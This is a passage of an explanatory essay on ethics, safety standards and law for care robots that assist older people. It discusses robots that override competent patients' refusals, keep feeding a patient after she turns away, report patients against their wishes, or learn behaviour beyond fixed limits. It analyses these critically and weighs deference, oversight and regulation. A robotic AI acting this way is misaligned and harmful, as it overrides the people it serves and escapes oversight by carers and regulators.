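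In slides on a robot with seven duties, Anderson and Anderson (2017) score these intrusions for respect for autonomy. In the situation they show, reminding the patient scores 0, warning her −1 and notifying someone −2. The man on the chair might also find the message to his daughter the worst of the three.

The Andersons assume that the patient is competent, so a robot that challenges her informed refusal is practising a mild form of hard paternalism. In its favour, the rule is short enough for anyone to read, and the robot can cite it when asked to justify its actions. The robot also leaves the patient alone when little is at stake.

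But nobody asks patients for their own figures. Suppose a man skips his water tablet on the morning of his granddaughter's wedding because he doesn't want to spend the day looking for a toilet. The robot has the doctor's figure for the risk to his heart, but nothing about how much the wedding matters to him. It will keep reminding him and may then report him. A "not today" button with room for a reason would at least let the doctor see why he skipped the tablet.

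The Andersons add that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This restriction would keep their kind of robot from deciding the popsicle case on its own, since Kubota and colleagues call it an open question how a robot should behave there.

### The slope to "authoritarian robotics"

Sharkey and Sharkey think that robots that help older people stay at home will probably have to act as "autonomous supervisors". Such a robot might warn a resident that the cooker is on and then turn it off. If she were about to walk into heavy traffic, it would be hard to say that the robot shouldn't stop her. But the same reasoning would let the robot restrain the man on the chair, take high-calorie food from someone to prevent harmful obesity, or guide a person back indoors whenever she went out. Sharkey and Sharkey compare this last case to imprisonment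 without trial, and warn that restraining people to keep them from harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

A slippery-slope argument needs a reason to think the first step makes later ones more likely, and this one has two. First, the steps use much of the same equipment, so a care home whose robot can catch a falling patient may need only new software to make it stop the patient from eating biscuits. Second, the same justification, that the robot has detected a danger, is used for each step. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that anyone should rely on the robot's sensors to determine what counts as a danger.

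The obvious reply to this slippery-slope argument is that societies often allow force in some cases without extending it to others. Police officers may use force to stop someone from jumping off a bridge, but not to stop her from eating unhealthy food. A robot's maker could set a similar limit by publishing a short list of dangers for which the robot may use force and preventing care homes from adding to it.

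Sharkey and Sharkey present as a model a smart home that engineers adapted to one man with dementia, after studying his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or the taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved. This is one case, and some patients would object to a machine that used a relative's voice. Still, the system never locked him in, relying instead on persuasion, alerts to staff and shut-offs he could override.

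### Freedom to make mistakes

Sorell and Draper see no reason why an 85-year-old who can still make her own decisions should be less free than a 45-year-old to take risks that her family dislikes. They list six values that a care robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They normally put autonomy first, and rank safety above it only when the threatened harm is major.

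Sorell and Draper's exception depends on what counts as major. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. A cautious designer could therefore use the exception to keep a frail patient in her chair. They reply that the threshold has to be high, and that carers who want to veto a patient's decision generally bear the burden of proof. They also show how a robot can deal with a danger without taking over. If a bath overflows, the robot or the house can shut off the water and then ask the resident, not her family, what to do next.

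Rehabilitation is a difficult case because physiotherapists coax patients into painful exercises and sometimes coerce them. One suggestion is that a robot's permission to do the same could depend on what the patient agreed to when the robot arrived.

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, compared these ideas with the views of 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. In 21 focus groups, older people, family carers and professional carers discussed four stories. In one, Louis, 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law, although he once lay on the floor for hours and became ill. In another, Marie has leg ulcers and should be walking more, but she has the robot fetch her drinks.

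Most participants looked for a compromise first. If that failed, older people tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Family carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Professional carers conceded less, and one would have told Louis that an alert after each fall was the "bare minimum" for continuing to support him at home.

Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade anyone and thought it should stop pressing after a while. One found it "Big Brother-ish" that the robot could both nag Marie and record whether she had moved. There was also concern that she would become dehydrated if the robot kept refusing to fetch her water. This is a real danger of using refusal as encouragement, because the robot can keep refusing for longer than she can safely go without water.

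Participants tended to put autonomy first, except in certain cases involving safety. This is close to the ranking Sorell and Draper had proposed, but they also wrote the stories and analysed many of the transcripts, looking partly for their own six values. The study is therefore better evidence of how people reason about such conflicts than of whether the ranking is right.

Some participants settled the conflicts by assuming that the patient had accepted terms along with the robot. One older person said that "you have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," so you have to accept what it does. This is fair if the patient knew the terms and could have turned them down. Louis isn't really free to refuse the alerts, because he may have to leave his home if he does.

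### Can a machine have the standing to be paternalistic?

Liedo goes further and argues that a robot should never act paternalistically towards a competent older person without human supervision. The argument concerns ROB-IN, a robot that a publicly funded Spanish project is developing for older people who live at home and don't depend on others for their care.

Part of the argument is that these users can decide for themselves, and that ROB-IN is no longer suitable for someone who can't. That is a reasonable rule for choosing users, but dementia usually develops slowly, and the robot may spend many months in the home of a person whose capacity to decide comes and goes.

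Liedo also draws on Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but it is less clear that a stranger may, even if the stranger is right. A robot can't have such a relationship with anyone. So a relative might be justified in taking the salt away from someone with a health problem, but a robot that knew as much about the person's diet would not be.

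If a care robot is only a tool, then perhaps a daughter who may hide the salt from her mother may also set the robot not to bring it. Liedo allows for this, holding that a robot may take part in paternalism by humans, which people should judge by the usual standards for human conduct. But a daughter who hides the salt herself is there when her mother gets upset, and can put it back. If she programmed the robot months ago and hasn't checked it since, she is hardly supervising it. She should at least receive a record of each refusal.

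Liedo's other two reasons are that relatives and health workers will still be around to handle difficult conflicts, and that running one's own life is part of living well, so overriding a patient damages some of the wellbeing it is meant to protect. The first reason depends on someone being available whenever a conflict arises, including at night. The robot can usually phone someone, but there is no time to wait for an answer when a patient is about to step into traffic.

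Taken literally, the ban would also seem to stop the robot from using the patient's own good as a reason to refuse the order on the balcony. It could still refuse for a different reason, that nobody should sell a machine that kills people on request.

### The case for letting the patient decide

The computer science paper *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for robots deferring to people. In its model, a robot can act at once or wait and let a person stop it. The argument might also apply to care robots.

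A robot can take a patient for a walk or let her decide whether to go. There is a 70% chance that the walk would be good for her, worth +10, and a 30% chance that it would be bad for her, worth −20. Staying in is worth 0. If the robot takes her without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets her decide and she never makes a mistake, she accepts the good walks and refuses the bad ones, so the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Letting her decide is better because she has information the robot lacks, such as how her hip feels.

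Real patients make mistakes. Let e be the probability that she refuses a good walk or accepts a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1 only when e is greater than 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot should let her decide even if her judgement is only a little better than a coin toss.

The same threshold applies after she has said no. Suppose she errs one time in five and the robot proposes 100 walks. She will wrongly refuse 14 of the 70 good ones and rightly refuse 24 of the 30 bad ones. If the robot overrode all 38 refusals, it would gain 140 from the good walks and lose 480 from the bad ones.

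For some patients and some decisions, e may well exceed 46%. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they really want can do better than one that follows every order, but that this advantage can disappear when the robot has the wrong model of the person. A care robot has to estimate e, and it can easily mistake its own errors for the patient's.

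Suppose the patient never errs and 30 of every 100 walks are bad for her, but the robot estimates that only five are. It expects a patient who never errs to refuse five walks, but she refuses 30. Solving 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.30 for her error rate, e, the robot gets about 28%. Its overconfidence also lowers the error rate above which it overrides her, from 46% to just under 10%. The robot would therefore override all her refusals, even though they were all correct.

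The values assigned to the walks matter as much as the probabilities. If a carer rates the harm of a bad walk at 5 instead of 20, the threshold falls to about 18%, and the robot may override a patient who is right four times out of five. Whether a patient has made a mistake also depends on whose values the robot uses. The man who skipped his tablet for the wedding made a mistake according to the doctor's figures, but not according to his own.

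The calculation also leaves out the harm of being overruled. If each override subtracts 10 for humiliation or lost trust, a good walk against the patient's will is worth 0 and a bad one −30, so overriding her is never better than accepting her refusal, however often she is wrong. A patient with advanced dementia might feel this harm less, or might be terrified, and the people who know her can judge that better than the robot can. The robot should therefore leave both the values and the estimate of e to them, and act against her stated wish on its own only when she is in serious danger and there is no time to wait for one of them to answer.

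## What do the safety standards require, and what do they leave out?

A daughter watching a robot feed her mother can't tell what it would do if a motor failed or a sensor came loose. Safety standards deal with questions like these. In a standard, a committee of experts sets out how safe a product has to be and how its maker can check that it is. The main standard for care robots comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

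Standards are usually voluntary, but ZDNet Korea (2026) quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, as saying that the market makes firms comply anyway. A maker has little choice but to comply if customers or regulators ask for a certificate.

### How a safety standard works

The maker first lists hazards, which are possible sources of harm. For each one it estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often someone is exposed to the hazard, how often things go wrong, and whether the person could avoid the harm. A fork that comes too fast is therefore a greater risk to a woman who can't move her trunk than to a healthy engineer, who can duck.

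The maker then reduces the risk in a fixed order. Design comes first, for example a blunt spoon or a motor too weak to hurt anyone. Protective measures come next, such as a sensor that stops the arm. Information comes last, in the form of warnings and instructions about the remaining risk, because, unlike a blunt spoon, it works only if someone reads and remembers it. Warnings and instructions also go out of date quickly when a robot adapts, since they describe how it behaved when they were written.

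### ISO 13482 and personal care robots

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually known as ISO 13482, applies this method to three types of robot. A mobile servant robot moves around and does tasks such as fetching a bottle. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's strength or abilities, and a person carrier robot transports people. A feeding arm clamped to a table doesn't fit any of these types neatly, but the standard also covers other robotic devices used in personal care.

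The standard was unusual in accepting that a robot may touch people. Makers of factory robots had traditionally kept people out of reach, but a robot that puts food in someone's mouth has to come into contact with them. ISO warned that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time. It later published pain limits for people who work beside factory robots, but these were based on tests with healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what would hurt an 85-year-old's gums.

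ISO 13482 also treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard. The maker can make the decisions more reliable or limit the damage a wrong one can do. If a robot feeds a patient who is allergic to peanuts, a better camera would help it recognise peanuts more reliably, but keeping them off her plate would protect her even if the camera failed. A robot that wrongly concludes that she likes to be fed quickly has also made a wrong decision, but under the standard this matters only if it creates an unacceptable risk of harm.

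Robots that count as medical devices fall outside ISO 13482. ISO's standard for factory robots, *Robotics* (2025), doesn't cover them either, because it excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people and service robots. A maker who turns a factory arm into a feeding robot by attaching a spoon therefore can't rely on the arm's industrial certificate.

### The revision

ISO has been revising the 2014 edition since November 2021, according to *Robotics*, the project record kept by the German standards body DIN. National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was still a final draft awaiting approval. That same month, the testing company Intertek was already advertising a webinar on "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The advertisement doesn't prove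 that the new edition had been published, and there is no official confirmation that ISO has published it since.

ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, shows the likely changes, although the final text may differ. It covers service robots in general, both personal and professional, and drops the clauses on robots that carry people. It adds requirements on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and gives much more detail on wearable robots, such as powered supports for the legs. One new clause deals with joint injuries when a wearable robot pushes a limb beyond its range of motion.

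There is no comparable chapter on feeding. A feeding arm would come under the general clauses, such as those on collisions, physical contact and autonomous decisions. This is a little disappointing, because one reason for the revision was that the first edition had too little on particular types of robot. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, gives that reason in *ISO/PWI 13482*, and adds that the 2014 requirements didn't fully reflect what robot parts on the market could do. Requirements that no manufacturer can meet don't protect patients, but a standard based on the parts available may require less safety than patients need.

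Patients' safety also depends on which uses the committee has in mind. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013) reported that ISO would base its first rules for nursing-care robots on Japanese government criteria. These covered help with walking, using the toilet and lifting patients, as well as monitoring people with dementia. The article did not list feeding among the main functions.

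### When the robot is a medical device

Three other standards matter once a feeding robot counts as a medical device:

- IEC 60601-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the basic safety of electrical medical equipment. It also covers "essential performance", the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. The equipment has to stay safe when any single part fails.
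- IEC 80601-2-78 adds requirements for robots used in rehabilitation, in assessing patients, or in compensating for or alleviating an impairment, if a powered part of the robot touches the patient. It leaves personal care robots to ISO 13482.
- ISO 14971 describes how to manage risk over a medical device's whole life. The maker decides in advance what risk it will accept, reduces the risks that exceed this, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

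During FEAST's home trial, the robot's arm fell, probably because of a drop in voltage. Under the single-failure rule, a maker selling that arm as a medical device would have to show that it couldn't fall on a patient if it lost power. ISO's draft standard for non-medical robots also has a clause on power failure, so a care robot that isn't sold as a medical device shouldn't drop its arm either.

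The maker's duty to keep collecting information after sale may matter more for a robot that learns, because some hazards appear only after months of use. If several robots learn to hurry their patients, the maker may notice the pattern. But ISO 14971 does not set the level of acceptable risk, so two makers can both follow it and accept different risks for similar robots.

Which standards apply depends largely on the arm's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. A firm that sells an arm as a dining aid that lets anyone eat with their hands free would probably treat ISO 13482 as the main standard. If it sold the same arm, with the same learning software, to compensate for lost arm function in people with spinal cord injuries, the purpose would much more likely be medical, and the three medical standards would become relevant.

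A firm might want to sell in both markets. ISO's draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within its scope, so the firm might have to work with both sets of standards. It would be better for the patient if both sets led to the same safeguards, since a robot's fork can cause the same injury however the robot is marketed.

### Fixed limits around the part that learns

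A maker can't test everything a learning robot might do. A robot with ten settings at three levels each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and the patient may move it to a new one next week. Engineers therefore usually set fixed limits on the part that learns. The learnt part generates a proposed movement, and a separate, simpler part of the control system checks its speed, force and distance, and reduces or blocks anything outside the limits. The maker then has to test the limits, which is much less work than testing every preference the robot might learn.

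The limits often depend on one another. The distance the spoon travels before it stops is roughly

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the time the robot takes to react and a is how sharply it can brake. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 100 cm/s², a spoon moving at 20 cm/s needs 2 + 2 = 4 cm to stop. At 40 cm/s it needs 4 + 8 = 12 cm, so doubling the speed triples the distance. If the spoon has to be able to stop within 5 cm, the highest safe speed is about 23 cm/s. When the robot learns that a patient would like 40, she will still get 23.

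ISO's draft takes its approach to such controls from established standards for machinery. One of them, ISO 13849, grades a safety function from a to e by how often it may fail dangerously. At level d, the second strictest, it must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. A robot that feeds someone for an hour and a half a day would take more than 1,800 years to reach a million hours. Even after retraining, the face-tracking program that Asgarian and colleagues tested failed on about one in ten photographs of people with dementia. The two figures measure different things, but the gap explains why engineers don't want to rely on face reading to prevent an injury.

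Fixed limits work only for dangers the robot can measure as a number. A limit on force, for example, won't stop the robot from serving peanuts to a patient who shouldn't eat them. A limit may also be wrong for a particular body, as Aimee Whitneck found with FEAST's fork, but only a person should be able to change it. If the learnt part could change it, the limit would no longer protect against what the robot learns.

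### A hazard table for the feeding robot

The table below applies the method to a feeding robot. Severity runs from 1 (brief discomfort) to 4 (death or permanent injury), and probability from 1 (very rare) to 4 (occurs during most meals). The risk is severity multiplied by probability, and in this example the maker has decided to reduce any risk above 4. The scores are invented, and real assessments often use more detailed scales.

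| Hazard | Severity × probability | Main measure | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork hits her teeth | 2 × 3 = 6 | Soft fork and a force limit | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Fork hits her eye as she turns | 4 × 2 = 8 | Blunt spoon, kept low, that stops if the camera loses her face | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Next bite arrives before she has swallowed | 4 × 2 = 8 | Smaller bites and a signal from her before each one | 4 × 1 = 4 |
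| Arm falls when the power fails | 3 × 2 = 6 | Brakes that lock without power | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Spoon enters her mouth gently after she has refused | 1 × 4 = 4 | None needed | 4 |

The third row also needs information, because a risk of choking remains. The instructions should make clear that someone trained to help has to be near enough to hear her.

In the last row, the woman turns her head away because she has had enough. The robot waits a few seconds, follows her face and slides the spoon between her lips. A spoon of yogurt weighing 30 grams presses down with about 0.3 newtons, well below the one newton at which Nanavati's robot stops its approach. The speed and distance are also within their limits. She isn't bruised or burned, so the maker gives the event the lowest severity score and doesn't have to do anything about it, even though it happens at most meals.

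The result depends on what the maker counts as harm. ISO's draft has a clause on mental stress, so an assessor could reasonably give being fed against one's will a severity of 2 because it is distressing. The risk would then be 8, and the maker would have to reduce it. But another assessor could follow the same method and keep the severity at 1 because the patient soon calmed down, and the two couldn't tell from the arithmetic which of them was right.

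The risk of choking is a stronger argument for making the robot stop when a patient turns away from food. Her mouth may still be full, and she could choke if the robot keeps feeding her. Since the robot can't tell this refusal from the others, a careful maker would have it stop for all of them. This would also protect a patient who has simply had enough to eat, though only because she might have been in danger. The argument is weaker for a refused face wash, where choking is unlikely.

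Another problem is that the method scores each event separately. Five unwanted spoonfuls a day is 1,825 a year, but each gets the same score as the first. A single blow to the teeth gets a higher score than any one spoonful, though many patients might prefer the blow to a year of unwanted spoonfuls.

The ISO draft reflects the same outlook when it defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot "that is permitted by the manufacturer". The definition is sensible for engineers, who have to separate intended touches from collisions. But it means that a spoon on a patient's tongue can count as allowed contact whether or not the patient agreed to it.

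### Ethical hazards and transparency

BSI's guide BS 8611, first published in 2016 and since revised, does cover this kind of harm. It extends the usual method to "ethical hazards", which are possible sources of harm to people's psychological wellbeing, to society or to the environment. Examples include deception, loss of privacy, excessive attachment to a robot, and a self-learning system that goes beyond its remit. The maker lists these hazards, estimates the risk of each and looks for ways to reduce it, as it would for a physical hazard such as a sharp edge.

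A maker who used BS 8611 would find it hard to give the last row of the table a 1, because the woman has lost control over what enters her body and may come to dread meals. The remedy could be a rule that after she turns her head, the robot doesn't bring the spoon back until she gives a clear signal. The maker would have to consider this harm, but someone would still have to judge how serious it is, and people will disagree about that more than they would about a broken tooth.

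BS 8611 is a guide made up of recommendations, so the standard itself doesn't oblige a maker to follow them, and a maker can't claim to comply with it as it could with a specification. A care home can still ask to see the maker's ethical risk assessment before it buys a robot, and it would learn something useful even if the maker has none.

IEEE 7001, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved in December 2021 and published in March 2022, concerns transparency. It sets out separately what users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes need to know about an autonomous system. For each group there are levels from 0 to 5. For users, they run roughly as follows:

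1. The user gets a manual that explains how the system will behave.
2. The user also gets interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

At level 3, the woman could ask the robot why it brought the spoon back. If it answered that she had opened her mouth, she could say that she had been yawning. At level 4, she could ask before lunch what it would do if she turned her head, and find the problem before it happened. A higher level is not always better for a particular patient. Level 5 could be exhausting over a meal, and a patient with dementia might get more from a picture on the screen than from any of these explanations.

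IEEE 7001 is also voluntary, though a buyer could write a particular level of transparency into a contract. Even then, the robot would only have to be transparent about what it does. A robot that answered "I will wait ten seconds and try again" would be transparent about ignoring a patient's refusal. A buyer should also ask who has checked the robot. The claim that FEAST complies with ISO 13482, for example, comes from its makers.

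The split between injury and ethics exists even though the experts are in contact with each other. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, which held a webinar on robot standards in 2026, Mohammad Osman Tokhi leads ISO's working group on service-robot safety and also chairs BSI's sub-committee on robot ethics. Committees probably find it easier to agree on how to measure force than on how to measure humiliation.

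### Safety as a relationship

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 misses the hardest part of the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview mainly about humanoid robots in homes, Lee argues that safety isn't a fixed property of a machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next.

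Suppose a feeding robot stops 7 cm from a patient's lips and she leans forward to take the bite. The robot learns that she will lean toward the spoon, so it stops at 8 cm, and later at 9. She leans further each time. The robot never exceeds a speed or force limit, and it stays further from her face than the required minimum. But after a month she is straining her neck at every meal. Neither a test of the robot alone nor a single meal with a volunteer would reveal this problem.

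Lee accepts that the standards recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but objects that they contain no binding pass marks, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise when people and robots interact. Makers can't avoid the problem by limiting where the robot works, as they would in a factory, because pets, clutter, visitors and frail residents are normal in a home.

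ISO (2020) published a technical report with test methods for personal care robots, and the 2024 draft has a heading for "verification and validation" under autonomous decisions. But BSI's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* explains that the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests will do. The point about test methods is therefore right only in the narrow sense that a manufacturer has no reason to test for ignored refusals if it hasn't listed them as a hazard. The complaint about enforcement seems less fair to the committee, because ISO can't punish anyone and enforcement has to come from governments and buyers.

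Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal. Working groups have to choose whose way of walking a robot should expect and how much risk is acceptable, and these choices involve values as well as engineering. Lee says that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in these groups. The interview doesn't include a reply from the committee.

There is some evidence that the committee has considered older people. A footnote in ISO's draft says that makers using certain standards on approach speeds and body measurements must consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", but it leaves the maker to find better figures. ISO also lists formal links between its robotics committee and other committees on assistive products and ergonomics. Experts on those committees may know a great deal about disability, but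 the links don't give people who need help with eating a part in the robotics committee's discussions.

Such a person could improve even a technical discussion. Suppose the committee wanted to test whether a robot stops when a patient refuses by turning their head away. If the robot stopped at all of 299 refusals, testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, because a robot that missed exactly one in 100 would have only about a 5% chance of stopping every time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the refusals are independent and typical of daily life, so the testers would need many patients with different conditions rather than repeated trials with one volunteer.

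A statistician can work out the figure of 299, but the people who may have to be fed by the robot should decide whether one ignored refusal in 100 is acceptable. For someone who refuses five spoonfuls a day, that rate would mean about 18 unwanted spoonfuls a year.

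## What does the law require of a care robot that keeps learning?

Governments and courts, unlike ISO, can order an unsafe feeding robot off the market or make its maker pay for an injury. Product law puts most of its duties on the maker, who has to meet many of them before the first sale. This works well for products that don't change, such as a spoon. But a robot that learns may treat its patient quite differently a year later, and lawmakers have only recently begun to write rules for that.

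### Machine or medical device?

In the EU, the rules that apply to a robot depend on its intended purpose. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products that their makers intend for medical purposes, including compensating for a disability. A feeding arm for people with spinal cord injuries would usually qualify, but a robot sold as a companion for lonely people would not. The maker of a medical device must show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks and keep collecting evidence after sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent inspection firm called a notified body checks this work, and the maker must tell it about substantial changes. The regulation has no specific rule for a device that changes itself.

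The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, does have such rules. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment. It covers most machines with powered moving parts. A medical robot must also meet its requirements where they are more specific than the medical ones, which is probably true of the rules on learning. The regulation calls learning "self-evolving behaviour" and sets these conditions:

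- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the robot to evolve.
- The robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the robot nor its operator may change a setting in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the robot at all times.

These conditions closely resemble the fixed limits that engineers already put around the part that learns. They could also cause problems for someone like Aimee Whitneck, who needed FEAST's fork to come closer than its 7 cm minimum. To let anyone choose 6 cm, a maker selling that robot would have to assess that distance in advance.

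Some of the regulation's ordinary requirements would suit patients well. The maker must avoid letting the machine set the pace of work and must reduce psychological stress. Where relevant, a learning machine must respond to people appropriately, for example with words, gestures or facial expressions, and must explain to its operator what it is going to do and why. But this part of the regulation is mainly about the "operator", the person who runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine. A woman who starts each bite with a switch is operating the robot, but if an aide starts it and she only eats, she may count only as an "exposed person", someone within the robot's reach. The regulation also defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health, so a spoonful offered gently after she has refused it may not count as a hazard.

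The regulation also requires only narrow records. Safety software in a learning machine must record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records are only for proving compliance to an authority that asks for them, so the regulation gives the patient's daughter no right to see them. The records don't have to explain why the robot inferred that her mother prefers to be fed quickly.

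The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists the categories of machinery that an outside body must assess, including safety components that learn. A maker can avoid this assessment by leaving safety to fixed limits and letting the robot learn only within them. This incentive is sensible for preventing injuries, but it means that the law may not require anyone outside the firm to check how the robot learns a patient's wishes.

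### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to covering the harms that machinery law leaves out. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both bans apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

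That condition excludes many cases. A robot that tells a patient her daughter will visit if she finishes her lunch is deceiving her, but one disappointment may not be significant harm. Getting her to read out her credit card number for a sponsor's meal kit is a much clearer case of significant harm. The case of the man whose robot replaced his evening phone calls with quizzes falls in between. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, so losing touch with his brother might count, if someone could show that the robot had exploited his dementia.

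The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a robot there generally may not read an aide's face for signs of unhappiness, though it may read a patient's. Software that infers distress probably counts as emotion recognition under the Act, but software that detects only pain or tiredness doesn't, because these are physical states. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and patients will generally have a right to know that a care home is using it on them.

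The Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Oversight means that a person can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. A care home must assign oversight to someone competent and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A daughter who runs the robot at home has no such duties, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

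The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a notice from a transport technology association. The main EU dates for care robots are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting age or disability |
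| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules, for products sold after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, and equivalent rules for machinery |

Under the Omnibus, medical devices stay under the AI Act, but by August 2027 the European Commission must specify which of the Act's duties makers can skip because medical law already gives equal protection. Machinery moves almost entirely to the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's. The list of provisions to carry over includes the design of human oversight, but not the duties of care homes. A home might therefore have fewer legal duties for a feeding robot sold as a machine than for the same robot sold as a medical device.

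The amended Act also lists the few articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the ban on manipulation isn't among them. Read literally, the Act could therefore exempt a robot from the ban because it is dangerous enough to count as high-risk. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that, and a court might well refuse to read the Act this way.

Many adaptive features won't be high-risk. AI built into a product generally counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the product. The Omnibus adds that AI used only for convenience or user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. AI that chooses a robot's music clearly isn't a safety component. AI that sets the wait between bites is one if too short a wait could make the patient choke, but a maker whose fixed limits rule out dangerous waits can argue that the learnt part endangers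 nobody.

A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether learning could count as such a change. Elsewhere in the Act, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. By analogy, a robot that first went on sale in July 2028 could probably keep learning for years under the old rules.

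### When the FDA regulates a care robot

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA has a category for "daily activity assist devices", such as eating aids for patients, which are in the lowest-risk class and usually need no review before sale. But the FDA wrote this category with modified utensils in mind, and a device loses its exemption from review if it works by a fundamentally different technology. A feeding robot that learns when to bring the spoon could well need a review.

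If a care robot needs FDA authorisation, its maker can ask the agency to approve future changes along with the robot by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. Under a 2022 law, a change consistent with an authorised plan doesn't need a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a change outside the plan still does. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), which is non-binding guidance, explains what to put in a plan. The FDA (2025) has since reissued it under the same title.

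A plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise require a new application. If the robot is exempt from review, there is no application to include a plan in.

### A plan for a feeding robot

Suppose a robot waits 20 seconds between bites when it leaves the factory, and adjusts the wait as it learns how a patient eats. Its maker's plan might read like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
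|---|---|
| Changes | After each meal, the robot may change this patient's wait by up to 1 second, within a range of 10 to 60 seconds. The change is automatic and affects only her robot. |
| Data | Recordings of meals with people who have the conditions the robot is for, with separate sets for training and testing |
| Retraining | The robot may learn a new wait. It may not alter the swallow detector or the limits. |
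| Testing | The spoon arrives before the patient has swallowed in fewer than 1 bite in 100. |
| Updates | The screen shows the new wait, and one button restores the old one. Repeated coughing restores the factory setting and alerts a carer. |
| Impact | A short wait could cause choking, and a long one could leave food cold and the patient tired. |

The FDA's guidance allows, in principle, for a robot that keeps learning. It covers automatic changes, which it calls "continuous learning", and changes that suit one patient rather than every user. It says that automatic changes add complexity, and suggests guardrails. The range of 10 to 60 seconds is one such guardrail.

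Testing is harder to arrange. As with the test of refusals, the maker needs 299 bites without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting this target. At 30 bites a meal, that takes ten meals with one patient, and by then the robot may have changed the wait ten times. The FDA also wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from other sites, which a single patient eating at her own table can't provide.

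The maker could instead test the whole range in advance on many patients. The risk of choking is highest at the shortest wait, so good results at 10 seconds would support the longer waits too. But a wait that is safe for nearly everyone may be too short for a woman who swallows slowly after a stroke. A swallowing specialist should therefore be able to raise the minimum wait for her, and the robot should not be able to lower it again.

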